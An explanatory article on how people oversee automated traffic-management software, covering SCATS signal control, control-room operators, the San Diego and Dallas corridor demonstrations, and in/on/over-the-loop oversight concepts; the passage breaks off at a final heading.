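# Human oversight of automated urban traffic management, and "augmented intelligence" as a safeguard

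## How city traffic is controlled, and by whom

Urban traffic management means keeping vehicles and people moving through a city on its existing road space. Its tools include traffic signals, electronic signs, cameras, limits on entry to motorways, and radio contact with bus drivers, police and repair crews. Software does a large part of this work. Some programs only advise the staff on duty, while others change signals or signs on their own. Human oversight of these programs means that people can notice errors, overrule the software, take over when it fails and answer for the results. The term "augmented intelligence", often used in this context, describes AI as a tool that strengthens human judgement rather than replacing it.

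### Cycle, split and offset

Drivers can enter a crossroads from four directions and then turn left, go straight on or turn right, which gives twelve possible routes that engineers call movements. Engineers group movements that can safely run together into phases, and only one phase runs at a time. Transport for NSW's *Traffic Signal Operation* (2024), the official signal manual of New South Wales, explains that the choice of phases is a compromise. Two phases waste little time, but drivers turning across the oncoming stream have to find their own gaps. With four phases no paths cross, but the junction handles less traffic. Between phases, a yellow light and then a moment of red in all directions let the junction empty. The civil engineer Hillhouse (2019), in *How Do Traffic Signals Work?*, gives a rule of thumb of one second of yellow for every 10 miles per hour of speed limit, and about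 a second of all-red.

Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* defines three numbers that describe how a signal runs. The cycle time is the total time needed to run every phase once. The split is the green time each phase gets out of that cycle. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one signal and at its neighbour.

Suppose a signal has a 90-second cycle. The main road might get 50 seconds of green and the side street 30, with the other 10 going to yellow and all-red. If the next signal is 300 metres away and traffic moves at 50 km/h, starting its green about 22 seconds later (the offset) lets cars that leave the first signal as it turns green reach the second just as it does the same. Drivers coming the other way may meet a red light, so engineers usually favour the heavier direction. The two signals also need the same cycle time (or one a simple fraction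 of the other), because otherwise the offset would drift with every cycle.

Longer cycles lose less time to changeovers, so they suit a crowded junction. They also make people wait longer for their turn, pedestrians included.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive signals

A fixed-time signal repeats a stored plan that engineers draw up for average conditions. It needs no detectors, so it has fewer parts that can fail, but it runs the same way whether the street is empty or a crash has just blocked it.

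Vehicle-actuated signals respond to the traffic at their own junction. The usual detector is a loop of wire in the road surface that senses the metal of a vehicle above it, but cameras and radar can also be used. The controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, gives each phase a minimum green time, extends it while vehicles keep arriving, and ends it when they stop arriving or the green reaches its maximum. It can skip a phase if nobody is waiting for it.

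Adaptive signal control continually retimes whole groups of signals, including the offsets between them. TRL's *SCOOT* (1981), which introduced the main British system, contrasted pre-set plans with frequent, small adjustments to match the latest traffic. SCOOT detects traffic well upstream of the stop line and uses a model to estimate the queue that will form there. The Sydney system, SCATS, mostly measures traffic at the stop line and has no such model, so it reacts to traffic that has just passed.

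### How SCATS works

The New South Wales government developed SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) in the early 1970s. According to the official SCATS brochure, the system is used at more than 65,000 junctions in over 200 cities. Dublin installed it in 1989 and had connected over 750 junctions by the time McCann wrote *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, which describes the system from the city council's perspective.

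Computers control traffic signals at two levels. The local controller at each junction ends a green early if traffic is light, skips phases and times the pedestrian crossings. A regional computer, which can handle up to 250 junctions, sets the cycle, splits and offsets for groups of neighbouring signals.

What the regional computer mainly needs to know is how well vehicles are using each green. A simple count would not settle this, since a low count can mean an empty road or a jam. SCATS therefore also measures the gaps between vehicles, as time during which nothing is over the detector, and turns them into a figure called the degree of saturation:

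DS = (g − (T − n × t)) / g

Here g is the green time, T is the total gap time during that green, n is the number of vehicles, and t is the average gap when the lane is flowing at its best. The term T − n × t is the wasted time, meaning the gap time beyond what the best flow requires. For example, if 16 vehicles cross during a 40-second green with 24 seconds of gaps between them, and the lane's best average gap is one second, then 8 seconds are wasted and the degree of saturation is 32/40, or 80%. A figure above 100% means vehicles are packed more tightly than at best flow. SCATS derives t from the highest flow it has recorded at that detector, so nobody has to enter it. If a day's highest flow falls too far short of that record, the system raises an alarm.

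SCATS uses these figures to set the timings. In Dublin the cycle usually has to stay between 40 and 120 seconds, and only main-road approaches can raise it much. For one group of signals, McCann gives settings of 100 seconds at 88% saturation and 120 seconds at 96%, with a linear scale between them. A reading of 90% therefore corresponded to 105 seconds, but SCATS set the cycle at 112, two seconds less than the previous one, because it also takes account of recent demand. For the splits, it either picks from a table of stored plans or shifts green time in small steps, to make competing approaches about equally saturated. Groups of signals can also link up along a road when traffic is heavy, which engineers call marriage, and separate when it thins out, which they call divorce.

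Staff shape nearly all of this in advance. They choose the minimum and maximum cycle lengths, the saturation levels that trigger a change, and which approaches can influence the cycle. They can also weight a detector's reading; for example, a factor of 80 reduces it to 80% of its measured value. The regional computer cannot change the safety timings, such as the all-red period.

Staff can also intervene by hand. Through a program called SCATS Access, they can watch a junction, change its settings, or open a corridor of green lights, for example for an ambulance. They can put a junction on a fixed plan if its detectors are faulty, or leave it to run on its own local timings. SCATS logs manual interventions. According to the brochure, one user can monitor at most ten sites at once, though a newer screen, SCATS Console, shows the live state of the whole network on a map.

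Few people intervene in the system during normal operation. Alan Finlay, a traffic engineer who spent many years on SCATS, told Brown in *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* that a well-configured installation should need little day-to-day intervention, but that somebody has to rethink the settings when a new motorway opens or streets become one-way. Ken McCallum, who helped to program SCATS, went further and called a person's local knowledge "better than anything that you could measure". Revising the settings is the job of signal engineers, who prepare the timings and limits and may never sit in a control room. In New South Wales, one team at Transport for NSW writes the plans and programming for about 4,600 signals.

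### Inside the control room

Operators in a traffic management centre watch the roads hour by hour. Sydney's centre dealt with about 70 incidents a day when it opened in 1999 and now handles more than 700, with 123 staff on site, according to GovTech Review's *NSW opens revamped transport management centre* (2025). An incident can be a crash, a stalled car or a mattress in the road. Operators can use cameras, signals, electronic signs, response crews and tow trucks to deal with it.

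*User requirements and scenario definition* (Canudas de Wit, Bellicot and colleagues, 2014) describes a visit to the control room for Grenoble's southern ring road. The researchers fitted five operators with eye-tracking headsets and observed them handling routine incidents, some live and some simulated. A broken-down lorry took about 15 minutes to resolve, while a motorcycle and a simulated object in the road took five or six.

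The researchers divided the operator's job into seven parts. The operator receives a report and checks that it is credible, works out what kind of incident it is, finds the place, judges the likely effect on traffic, starts a response, checks that drivers are complying, and closes the log. In practice the parts overlapped, and operators approached them differently. In four of the six sessions the operator searched the cameras to find the incident, and in the other two the operator started from the map and used a camera to confirm. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked mostly at the incident form and the map, and rather less at the camera pictures.

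Operators have limited freedom in how they respond to an incident. Once the operator has entered the type of incident, the software proposes a response, and the operator accepts it or picks another. Sign messages come from a fixed set, and if none fits, the operator needs approval from the responsible agencies to write a new one. Judgement matters more in predicting consequences. For example, closing a lane just before the rush hour disrupts traffic far more than closing it in mid-afternoon. The researchers found that operators relied on experience for these predictions, with little help from their software.

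The Grenoble study looked at routine incidents, partly because they made up most of the work and partly because the control room would have asked the observers to leave if something serious had happened. The study therefore does not show how the same people behave in a crisis.

American control rooms differed in the early 1990s. Kelly, Gerth and Whaley (1995), in *Comparable Systems Analysis*, interviewed staff at eleven centres in North America and Europe, not all of them for road traffic. In Los Angeles, software adjusted the street signals, and operators occasionally overrode it manually and wrote their own timing plan for a sports event or holiday shopping. Minneapolis had 108 cameras and 96 monitors. Anaheim had a console meant for several operators, but often only one was on duty. At the Los Angeles motorway centre, a highway patrol officer worked in the control room, which sped up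 emergency response.

A recent comparison comes from Virginia, where Goodall visited all five of the state's centres between September 2023 and March 2024 (*Transportation Operations Center Operator Retention and Workload Mitigation Strategies*, 2025). The centres manage major roads day and night. Operators learn of most incidents from the emergency dispatchers' computer feed, and of others from police phone calls and radio reports from the state's roadside patrols. They watch the cameras continuously, but mainly to find out more about incidents they already know of. They then update signs and public travel information, and pass requests to maintenance crews. Most centres paid new operators $17 to $19 an hour, and the operators were contract staff, not state employees.

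Neither Goodall nor the Grenoble researchers timed a whole shift, so the exact share of routine work is unknown, but it clearly varies with the time of day. In Virginia, the evening peak was the busiest and most stressful time, while some operators liked the night shift for its slow pace. Much of the work is regular enough for managers to count. The TMC Pooled-Fund Study's *Transportation Management Center (TMC) Operator Performance*, a 2026 guide for American highway agencies, suggests counting the sign changes, camera movements, incidents entered and notifications sent per shift. Iowa scores its operators on how accurately they carry out required tasks and expects at least 97%. Its supervisors also check sign messages before the public sees them.

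### Other systems, and the people beside them

Short-term traffic prediction combines live detector data with past records to estimate speeds, flows or journey times minutes ahead. Kelly and colleagues described a planned system that would predict traffic 5 to 30 minutes ahead. Until it arrived, experienced operators made these predictions themselves. Operators are still the main users of traffic predictions, for example when deciding whether to warn drivers before a queue forms.

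Automatic incident detection identifies possible crashes and breakdowns from camera images or from sensor data, such as a sudden fall in speed. In the early 1990s, methods that used loop sensors in the road missed many incidents and were slow to detect others, and operators in Toronto preferred to watch the cameras. Georgia now uses automatic detection on video. An operator typically checks the alarm and then calls the police or a roadside patrol. The police officer at the scene may close lanes or direct traffic by hand.

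Ramp metering uses a traffic light on the slip road to a motorway to let cars in a few at a time, so that the main flow does not break down. Cars queue on the ramp, and the queue can spill back into city streets. Signal engineers set the rules for the rate of entry, and an operator watches the result. In the 1990s, the Minneapolis meters adjusted automatically to traffic but had a manual override.

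Bus holding is meant to reduce bunching. A late bus has more passengers to pick up at every stop and falls further behind, while the bus after it has fewer and catches up. Software can recommend or order that a bus wait at a stop to even out the gaps. A bus supervisor in the transit control room monitors the line and talks to drivers by radio, and the driver holds the bus while passengers wait on board. In the 1990s, Amsterdam's transit centre used traffic signals to address the related problem of lateness, giving a late tram or bus priority at the lights until it was back on schedule.

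Before a train can pass through a railway junction, a signaller has to set its route by moving the points (the movable rails that steer the train) and clearing the signals. Automatic route setting can request routes instead, using the timetable and the positions of the trains. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any combination of routes that could bring two trains into conflict. The signaller monitors the sequence of routes and can set them by hand, for instance to let a delayed express go first. The train driver follows the signals whether the route was set automatically or by hand.

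## Decision support and automated actuation

Decision support and automated actuation are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the operator does nothing. The incident software in Grenoble waited for an operator to accept its proposal, while automatic route setting on a railway sets routes whether or not the signaller is watching.

A traffic management system is decision support if its output has no effect until a person acts on it. It is automated actuation if signals, signs or vehicle movements change even when the operator does nothing. Operators may fail to act for many reasons, such as a call from the police, a second crash or a message nobody saw. In these cases, the software's plan still takes effect under automated actuation, but not under decision support.

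When nobody is watching, a good diversion plan from a decision support system goes unused while the queue grows, and automated actuation may send drivers down a road that a burst water main has just closed. Which failure is worse depends on the plan, so the test shows when somebody has to be paying attention, but not which kind of system is safer.

The distinction between decision support and automated actuation applies to each function separately. SCATS changes the splits at a junction automatically, but it opens a corridor of green lights for an ambulance only if somebody requests one.

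### Four stages of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which a yes-or-no test does not capture.

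They used a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, narrows them down to a few, or suggests just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ in what the person finds out afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

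The line between decision support and automated actuation falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. If the operator does not respond, a level 5 system takes no action, while a level 6 system goes ahead with the action it proposed. On the operator's screen, the only difference may be a "reject" button in place of an "accept" button.

Four common systems fit the model as follows.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out | If nobody acts |
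|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion forecast | Software | Software | Person | Person | Traffic control stays as it was |
| Incident alarm | Software | Software, then a person checks | Person | Person | Traffic control stays as it was |
| Recommended response plan | Mostly software | Software | Software suggests, person decides | Often software, after approval | Traffic control stays as it was |
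| Adaptive signals | Software | Software | Software | Software | Signals keep changing |

The first three systems are all decision support, but they leave different amounts of work to the operator. If a system only forecasts that a queue will reach a junction in 20 minutes, the operator still has to think of a response. If it recommends a plan, the operator may retime a dozen signals and rewrite several signs with one click. The last stage can therefore be almost fully automatic even in a system that never acts without permission.

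Parasuraman and his colleagues thought the appropriate level of automation varied by stage. They were fairly comfortable with automating the gathering and analysis of information, provided the software was reliable. For risky decisions, they preferred that software suggest actions rather than take them.

### Where the line is hard to draw

If a traffic plan takes effect unless an operator vetoes it within a few minutes, this is automated actuation, because the plan would go ahead even with nobody in the control room. Whether this veto window is long enough depends on the operator's workload. Five minutes is plenty for reviewing a plan during one minor incident, but may be too short when three crashes happen at once.

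A single recommendation with an "accept" button is decision support rather than automated actuation, even if the operator accepts every time. The operator may still have little control, because the software has already discarded the alternatives. An operator can fairly easily reject a plan that is obviously bad, but one who sees only a single plan can hardly know that another would have been better.

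People can also approve plans in advance and let software trigger them. This is automated actuation too, because nobody has to act when the plan runs. The people who approved the plan exercised their judgement earlier, about a type of incident rather than the current one. Someone who approved a diversion in January, for example, did not know about the roadworks in June. A control room can also keep a library of approved plans and have an operator release each one, which is not automated actuation because the trigger is not automatic.

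Lastly, a forecast can feed a controller directly. A forecasting program is decision support when it draws a map for an operator, but the same program is part of automated actuation when its output sets the signals. Its errors then affect traffic without anyone having read the forecast.

### The I-15 corridor in San Diego

A system in San Diego combined several of these cases along a 21-mile stretch of the I-15 motorway and the main roads beside it. *Integrated Corridor Management Initiative* (Lee and Pack, 2012) put weekday traffic on the motorway's main lanes at 170,000 to 290,000 vehicles. The state transport department ran the motorway and its ramp meters, three cities ran traffic signals nearby, and two transit agencies ran the buses. The San Diego Association of Governments (SANDAG), a regional planning body, led the project.

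Its core was a program called the decision support system. Lee and Pack, who wrote its pre-launch evaluation plan, described it as giving operators a response plan. It went live in March 2013 and entered full operation in February 2014, after nearly a year of testing and repairs. *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) gives the fullest account of how it worked.

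Every 15 minutes, the software compared traffic with what was normal for that day and time, and created an "event" if the difference was large enough. Staff chose the thresholds, including how far speeds had to drop. Events also came from the highway patrol's dispatch computer, and operators could enter them by hand. Operators confirmed a new event before the software began planning.

The software then checked which devices it could use. It could not use a sign showing a child-abduction alert or a signal that a city had withdrawn. From the remaining devices it built several response plans, which could change signal timings, ramp meters, the I-15 Express Lanes, electronic signs and bus routes. The plans were more drastic when the incident was serious and the roads were full. A blocked hard shoulder at the weekend might justify a slight change to the ramp meters, while two closed lanes in the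 rush hour could justify signs diverting drivers onto another road.

Aimsun Online simulated the next 60 minutes of traffic, vehicle by vehicle, once for each plan and once for doing nothing. It estimated how many people would be travelling and where by comparing live traffic counts with past patterns for 11 kinds of day, such as a Friday, a rainy weekday or Christmas. That estimate could take ten minutes, but the simulation usually took less than three, so the software reused its latest estimate and ran a new simulation every five minutes.

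**Scoring.** The score was the percentage by which a plan would cut delay compared with doing nothing. The software counted the delay to people, not vehicles. For each stretch of road, it multiplied the number of vehicles of each type by the average number of people in them, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the average delay per vehicle:

person-delay = (people per solo car × solo cars + people per shared car × shared cars + people per truck × trucks + people per bus × buses) × delay per vehicle

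If a queue delays everyone by one minute, the total delay is 1,000 person-minutes for 1,000 cars carrying only a driver, and 800 for 20 buses carrying 40 people each. Staff could also weight the four quarters of the hour differently. In one example, the second quarter counted for 40% of the score and the first for 20%, because putting a plan into effect takes time.

Scores were often small. For one incident that was expected to block four lanes for three hours, the software produced five plans. The best would have cut delay by 0.29%, and two of the others would have increased it by 5.20% and 3.87%.

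At first the software added up delay across the whole corridor, which made local plans look trivial, and operators often disregarded them. The project team then limited the calculation to a box around the incident, plus roads further away where the plan would make a noticeable difference. This made plans easier to compare, but it also made the same plan look more impressive when its benefit to drivers had not changed. Operators therefore need to know which roads a displayed percentage covers.

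Scores could also be wrong. In April 2014, the team corrected a bug in the calculation. That November, they found that a data service was rejecting low traffic counts from just beyond an incident as faulty. The counts were low because the incident was holding traffic back. The software had been filling the gap with historical figures, which made the scores swing wildly.

**Approval.** A plan went to every agency whose devices it would change, and all of them had to approve. If one refused, the plan was rejected or put on hold. Administrators could choose among four settings for a type of device:

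- Unavailable: no plan could use it.
- Auto approve: plans could use it without asking anybody.
- Deny on timeout: if nobody answered in time, the answer was no.
- Approve on timeout: if nobody answered in time, the answer was yes.

After approval, the software sent commands to the signals, meters and other devices. It went on measuring traffic, and at the next check it either kept the plan or drew up a new one.

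### What silence meant

San Diego began with deny on timeout, so that operators would have to look at each recommendation. In March 2014 the agencies switched to approve on timeout because, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites*, they had become comfortable enough with the system to let plans go ahead when the time ran out.

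This one setting turned decision support into automated actuation. The forecasts, scores and "reject" button worked as before, and the name stayed the same.

Two months later, World Highways' *California traffic management system using simulation has successful trial* carried a SANDAG statement about a test that spring. The partner agencies had gathered to watch what SANDAG called the first "fully automated" handling in the United States of a motorway incident across several kinds of transport. SANDAG said the decision was "entirely based on automatically triggered real-time simulations". The article also called the software a decision support system.

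SANDAG did not say which approval setting the test used, or whether anybody present could have stopped the plan. It is also unclear whether an operator first had to confirm the event, as in the normal process. If so, the plan would not have run without that confirmation. The phrase "automatically triggered" suggests that no operator had to confirm it, at least on that day.

The length of the veto window is not public. Dion and Skabardonis mention five minutes, but only as an example of what an administrator might set. Indirect evidence comes from late 2014, when the team raised the minimum running time of a plan from 15 to 22 minutes so that it would cover a new evaluation, a request to change the plan and the confirmation. Approval had to fit within that time, so operators probably had minutes to respond.

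The default matters a great deal when several agencies must approve a plan. Suppose a plan needs four agencies, and each has someone free to answer 90% of the time. All four would answer only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so about a third of good plans would lapse under deny on timeout, while all of them would go ahead under approve on timeout.

The chance of a bad plan getting through depends on how many of the four operators could spot the mistake. If each operator were busy one time in ten and any of them could spot it, all four would have to be busy at once for it to get through, which would happen once in 10,000 times. But San Diego's software told operators about the changes to their own devices. If only one city could tell that the new timings would jam its streets, the mistake would get through one time in ten, whenever that city's operator was busy. These figures are invented, and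 the real ones would probably be worse, because a large crash keeps everybody busy at the same time.

The agencies had planned later phases with automatic approval, though the state transport department's operators would still review sign messages. The log of changes up to June 2015 records the move to approval on timeout but no move to approval without any review. By then, one of the project's lessons was that signal and ramp-meter plans should ideally take effect automatically, while sign messages generally needed an operator's approval.

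### How often the system acted

The agencies approved plans on timeout from March 2014, but few plans reached that stage. A plan also needed a minimum score, initially 25%. In the first week that Dion and Skabardonis sampled, in April 2014, the system identified 35 events and drew up plans for none of them. In May, after staff made it more sensitive to congestion, it drew up plans for 60 of 78 events. The total over 14 sample periods of one to two weeks each, up to June 2015, was 440 events.

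These events triggered planning but did not themselves change anything on the road. Most plans scored between −5 and +5. Staff lowered the minimum to 18% and then 8% in May 2014, to 7% in March 2015 and to 6% that May. Some team members did not want to lower it further because they worried that frequent responses would disrupt the corridor.

An incident in Escondido on 25 March 2015 was typical. The software produced plans ten times between 8:34 and 10:32 a.m. It scored two of them, at 3.9% and 1.4%, and carried out none, because the minimum score was then 7%.

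Federal evaluators later counted only 17 plans carried out in San Diego during the demonstration. The limit people had set beforehand therefore stopped far more plans than any operator could have vetoed. The demonstration is also weak evidence about the veto window, because the performance summary has no count of vetoes and too few plans got through for even a complete record to show much about how well operators catch bad ones.

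There were also too few cases to measure the effect on traffic directly. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program*, the evaluators abandoned a before-and-after field comparison and relied mainly on simulation. The estimated travel-time savings therefore come from the same kind of model that chose the plans.

### Dallas kept a person in the way

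The federal government paid for a second demonstration in Dallas, on 28 miles of the US-75 motorway. It became operational in April 2013, a month after San Diego's launch. Here too the software recommended response plans, but people had to release them.

The agencies wrote and approved over 400 plans in advance, and rules then matched a plan to the incident. The Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* gives some of these rules. They called for a short diversion onto the road alongside the motorway if the incident affected at least one lane, motorway speed was below 30 miles per hour, the queue was between half a mile and a mile long, and the road alongside was moving faster than 20 miles per hour. A longer queue called for a longer diversion. If the road alongside had slowed down as well, the rules might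 send drivers to a parallel avenue. They brought in public transport only when the queue was at least four miles long and traffic on both alternatives was crawling.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's final report on the project, from August 2015, describes two human steps. First, a coordinator approved or rejected the recommended plan. The software then sent an approved plan to the agencies, whose staff reported whether they were ready, decided on their part of the plan, and confirmed when it was running. The agencies never got the plan if the coordinator did nothing, and an agency that did nothing kept its signals as they were.

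According to the department's earlier fact sheet on the two sites, the Dallas team decided to drop the coordinator's approval so that agencies would get plans directly. The final report still includes that step, so it is not clear how long the step lasted. Dropping it would have made the process quicker, but plans would still not have taken effect unless the agencies acted.

Dallas published monthly counts. From October 2013 to December 2014, excluding one month without data, there were 1,527 events during operating hours, and the software recommended 319 plans. A breakdown is available for all but one of those months. It covers 301 plans, of which 246 were for information only and 55 were ones the agencies could implement. An operator in Dallas would therefore have had about four such decisions a month, which is a manageable number. Agencies rarely rejected a plan.

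This does not prove that the plans were good or that the operators checked them carefully. The two sites also used different simulators, so their results are little help in judging whether approval or a veto works better. The arrangements can still be compared by what they required of people. Dallas needed people who were available and knew what to do, while San Diego needed people who would notice in time that something was wrong.

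### After the demonstrations

The Dallas agencies had originally hoped to automate the response once operators trusted the software's recommendations, but they stopped running the automated decision support after about a year. By then, operators had learned which plans the software would recommend in which conditions, and they did not think it was worth paying to keep the traffic model up to date. They kept the shared data and many of the plans, which they continued to choose by hand. Some operators still wanted the software back, along with a full-time coordinator, but there was no money for a coordinator.

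San Diego kept its system. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021), it was not used daily and proved useful mainly for unusual events such as major crashes, bad weather and sports fixtures. California's transport department has since started a programme to bring similar systems to other corridors, and Iowa and Tennessee have their own projects.

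SANDAG also still describes the San Diego system in two ways. In its catalogue of regional systems, it lists the system as an existing one that recommends courses of action to transport operators. In *Transportation Technology & Operational Improvements*, a summary of its 2025 regional plan, it writes that signals and ramp meters "can now adjust automatically" to manage traffic around major crashes. Both descriptions may be true, for different devices or settings, but neither covers what happens when the operator is out of the room.

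### Signal-control agents in 2026

Newer systems in China cover many more junctions than the American corridors did, and the public knows less about who approves their decisions. Since June 2026, Beijing's Chaoyang district has installed what its supplier, Qianfang Technology, calls AI agents at 62 junctions. The company described five of them, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation, in People's Daily Online's *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026). The diagnosis agent scans the network day and night for 30 kinds of traffic condition and looks for their causes. The optimisation agent produces new timings, and the control agent puts them into effect.

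This covers all four stages of the Parasuraman model, and the company calls the whole process a closed loop, which suggests automated actuation. The city's traffic authority guided the installation, but neither the company nor the newspaper explains whether an official approves new timings, has time to veto them, or only sees them afterwards.

The newspaper reports that drivers making a round trip along Chaoyang Road in quiet periods, through 58 signals, stopped at red 7 or 8 times, down from 18 or 19. It gives no figures for rush hour, when there is less spare green time to allocate, or for people waiting on the side streets.

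Shanghai's system is much larger. People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that average speeds rose by 4.1% at the more than 1,200 junctions covered, 14.3% on 15 major stretches of road and 12% in five central areas. The article does not explain how these gains were measured or give the baseline period.

One example from Shanghai looks like decision support because, in the newspaper's account, software did the analysis and the traffic authority took the action. AI analysis traced regular jams at a junction near Changhai Hospital to the hospital's car park, which filled up and left cars queuing in the road. The authority then changed how 20 junctions in the surrounding area worked together. The newspaper, citing data from online navigation services, reports that speeds rose by 13.2% even though traffic increased by 14.9%.

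Elsewhere, the same article calls the AI an "assistant" but also describes it controlling signals within milliseconds, which would leave no time for a human veto. Shanghai may well use human approval for redesigning an area and automatic control for second-by-second changes, but its approval rules are not public either.

Neither article says whether these agents use language models, but researchers have tried that in simulation. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a written description of the queues at a junction and had it choose which phase should get the next green. Nobody could sensibly approve each of those choices, because a junction needs a new one every minute or so, all day. A language model that drafts a timing plan for the coming week would be far easier to supervise, since an engineer could read the plan, test it and reject it before any signal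 changed.

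## Where the person stands: in, on or over the loop

An engineer who checks next week's timing plan and an operator who watches tonight's traffic may both supervise the same signals, but from different positions. People usually describe these positions as in, on or over a loop. In adaptive signal control, detectors measure the traffic, a computer works out new timings, the signals change, drivers respond, and the detectors measure the traffic again. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people use these terms, reproduces an early diagram by Sheridan and colleagues that adds a person to this kind of loop.

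A person is in the loop if nothing happens until that person acts. Bus holding works this way when the software only advises. The software may recommend that a bus wait two minutes at a stop, but the bus leaves as usual unless the supervisor radios the driver.

A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. A railway signaller who supervises automatic route setting is in this position.

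A person over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews the results, but doesn't handle individual actions. Signal engineers do this for SCATS when they choose the shortest and longest cycles and later check how the junctions are performing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) notes that SCATS and SCOOT need recurring human supervision to keep performing well.

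In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D describe how each position tends to fail. People in the loop start approving without thinking when there are too many decisions. People on the loop lose concentration. People over the loop see totals and averages, so they learn late about harm to individuals. For example, an engineer who reviews average delay might not notice for months that one crossing keeps pedestrians waiting for two minutes.

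Not everyone uses the terms this way. The PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines define "in the loop" as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. By that definition, an operator who can veto every plan would be in the loop, even though plans go ahead unless vetoed. *Humanwashing* argues that placing a person "in, on or even next to" the loop tells readers little about who controls what. For instance, an operator may see every signal change on a map but be unable to alter any of them.

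### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify a person's role by whether the system would still produce its output if that person did nothing, rather than by the person's position relative to a loop. The role is constitutive if the system would not produce the output without the person, and corrective if it would but the person could prevent or change the output. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

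This puts the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where decision support meets automated actuation. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to veto changes the kind of role the person has, whereas on the scale it is one more step towards automation.

An operator can intervene while an automated system runs, an engineer can study its logs afterwards and adjust the settings, and someone can set limits before it starts. Baum and Laux call all three "on the loop", so their term includes people whom others describe as "over the loop". One of their examples is emergency braking in a self-driving car. Nobody could correct the braking as it happens, but a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. Similarly, an engineer cannot judge each green at an adaptive signal but can decide how long a green may last.

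Their most controversial claim is that only corrective work counts as oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. In their view, someone whose action the process needs to run is part of the process rather than its overseer. That person may also find it hard to keep the critical distance that oversight requires.

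### The operator who approves every diversion

An operator who must approve every diversion before it starts has a constitutive role, because no diversion can happen without that approval. By Baum and Laux's definition, approving diversions is therefore not oversight.

The claim is convincing if the operator approves everything. Suppose the software recommends 50 diversions in a year, three of them lead into roadworks, and the operator accepts all 50. Automatic approval would have produced the same result faster. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an approval step that people complete routinely provides no oversight.

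If the operator rejects those three diversions, the approval step keeps traffic out of the roadworks, just as a veto would have. This seems to count as oversight. An approval step can stop harm, provided the approver has the time and information to recognise a bad plan.

Other researchers count approval as oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the person in the loop two jobs: preventing unintended harm, an idea from aviation, and authorising consequential actions, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. When Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply their account of oversight to air traffic control in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they count each decision to accept or override a suggestion as oversight. Baum and Laux are among its co-authors.

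The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, depending on the process in question. A diversion cannot start without the operator, but the software's recommendation appears on the screen without any action from the operator, who can correct it before it affects any driver. The operator is therefore part of the process that diverts traffic and can also oversee the software that recommends diversions.

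Part of their claim remains a useful warning that a record of approvals does not prove anyone was exercising oversight. Combining the roles also creates a conflict, for instance if managers judge an operator by how quickly diversions start. To address these problems, Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the pattern of decisions and having the software flag where an operator's judgement departs from a separate benchmark.

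### What the approver needs to know

An approver may need a lot of information. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the Italian motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia, whose radio-room operators have to consider traffic and weather while coordinating police, emergency services and road crews. The operators' manual is 600 pages long, and the researchers found that its procedures often did not fully fit real incidents.

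Cercola and colleagues built a system to advise these operators. One version uses a language model to turn a description of an incident into structured data, then finds the most similar past incident and recommends a sequence of actions, such as calling the police and closing a lane. It also estimates how long the incident will last and how likely a further event is, which would help operators decide whether a diversion is worthwhile.

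The system chooses the sequence with the lowest expected cost. The cost of taking action a in situation s is:

c(s, a) = T(s, a) + penalty / n(s, a)

Here T is the time the action takes, n is how often operators have taken it in that situation, and the penalty is the average time an action takes. If the average is 10 minutes, an 8-minute action that operators have tried once has a score of 8 + 10 = 18. A 12-minute action that they have taken 100 times has a score of 12 + 0.1 = 12.1. Other things being equal, the system recommends the slower but more familiar action because its score is lower.

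This is reasonable, because a single quick success may have been luck. But it also means that the system can learn operators' bad habits and recommend them back to them, and the operators will probably find the advice sensible. Their agreement with the system is then weak evidence that the advice is right. Baum and Laux make a related distinction between people who form their own judgement alongside a system and people whose judgement depends on how the system presents the world. Someone who approves diversions needs at least one independent source of information, such as a camera or a call to the police officer at the scene.

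People have so far had little experience of approving a language model's traffic plans in daily work. Of the 127 reports that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, one described a supervised live pilot and none documented sustained routine use. The researchers call for explicit approval of proposed incident responses, and for checks that no facts are missing and that the necessary crews are available.

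### How many decisions a person can check

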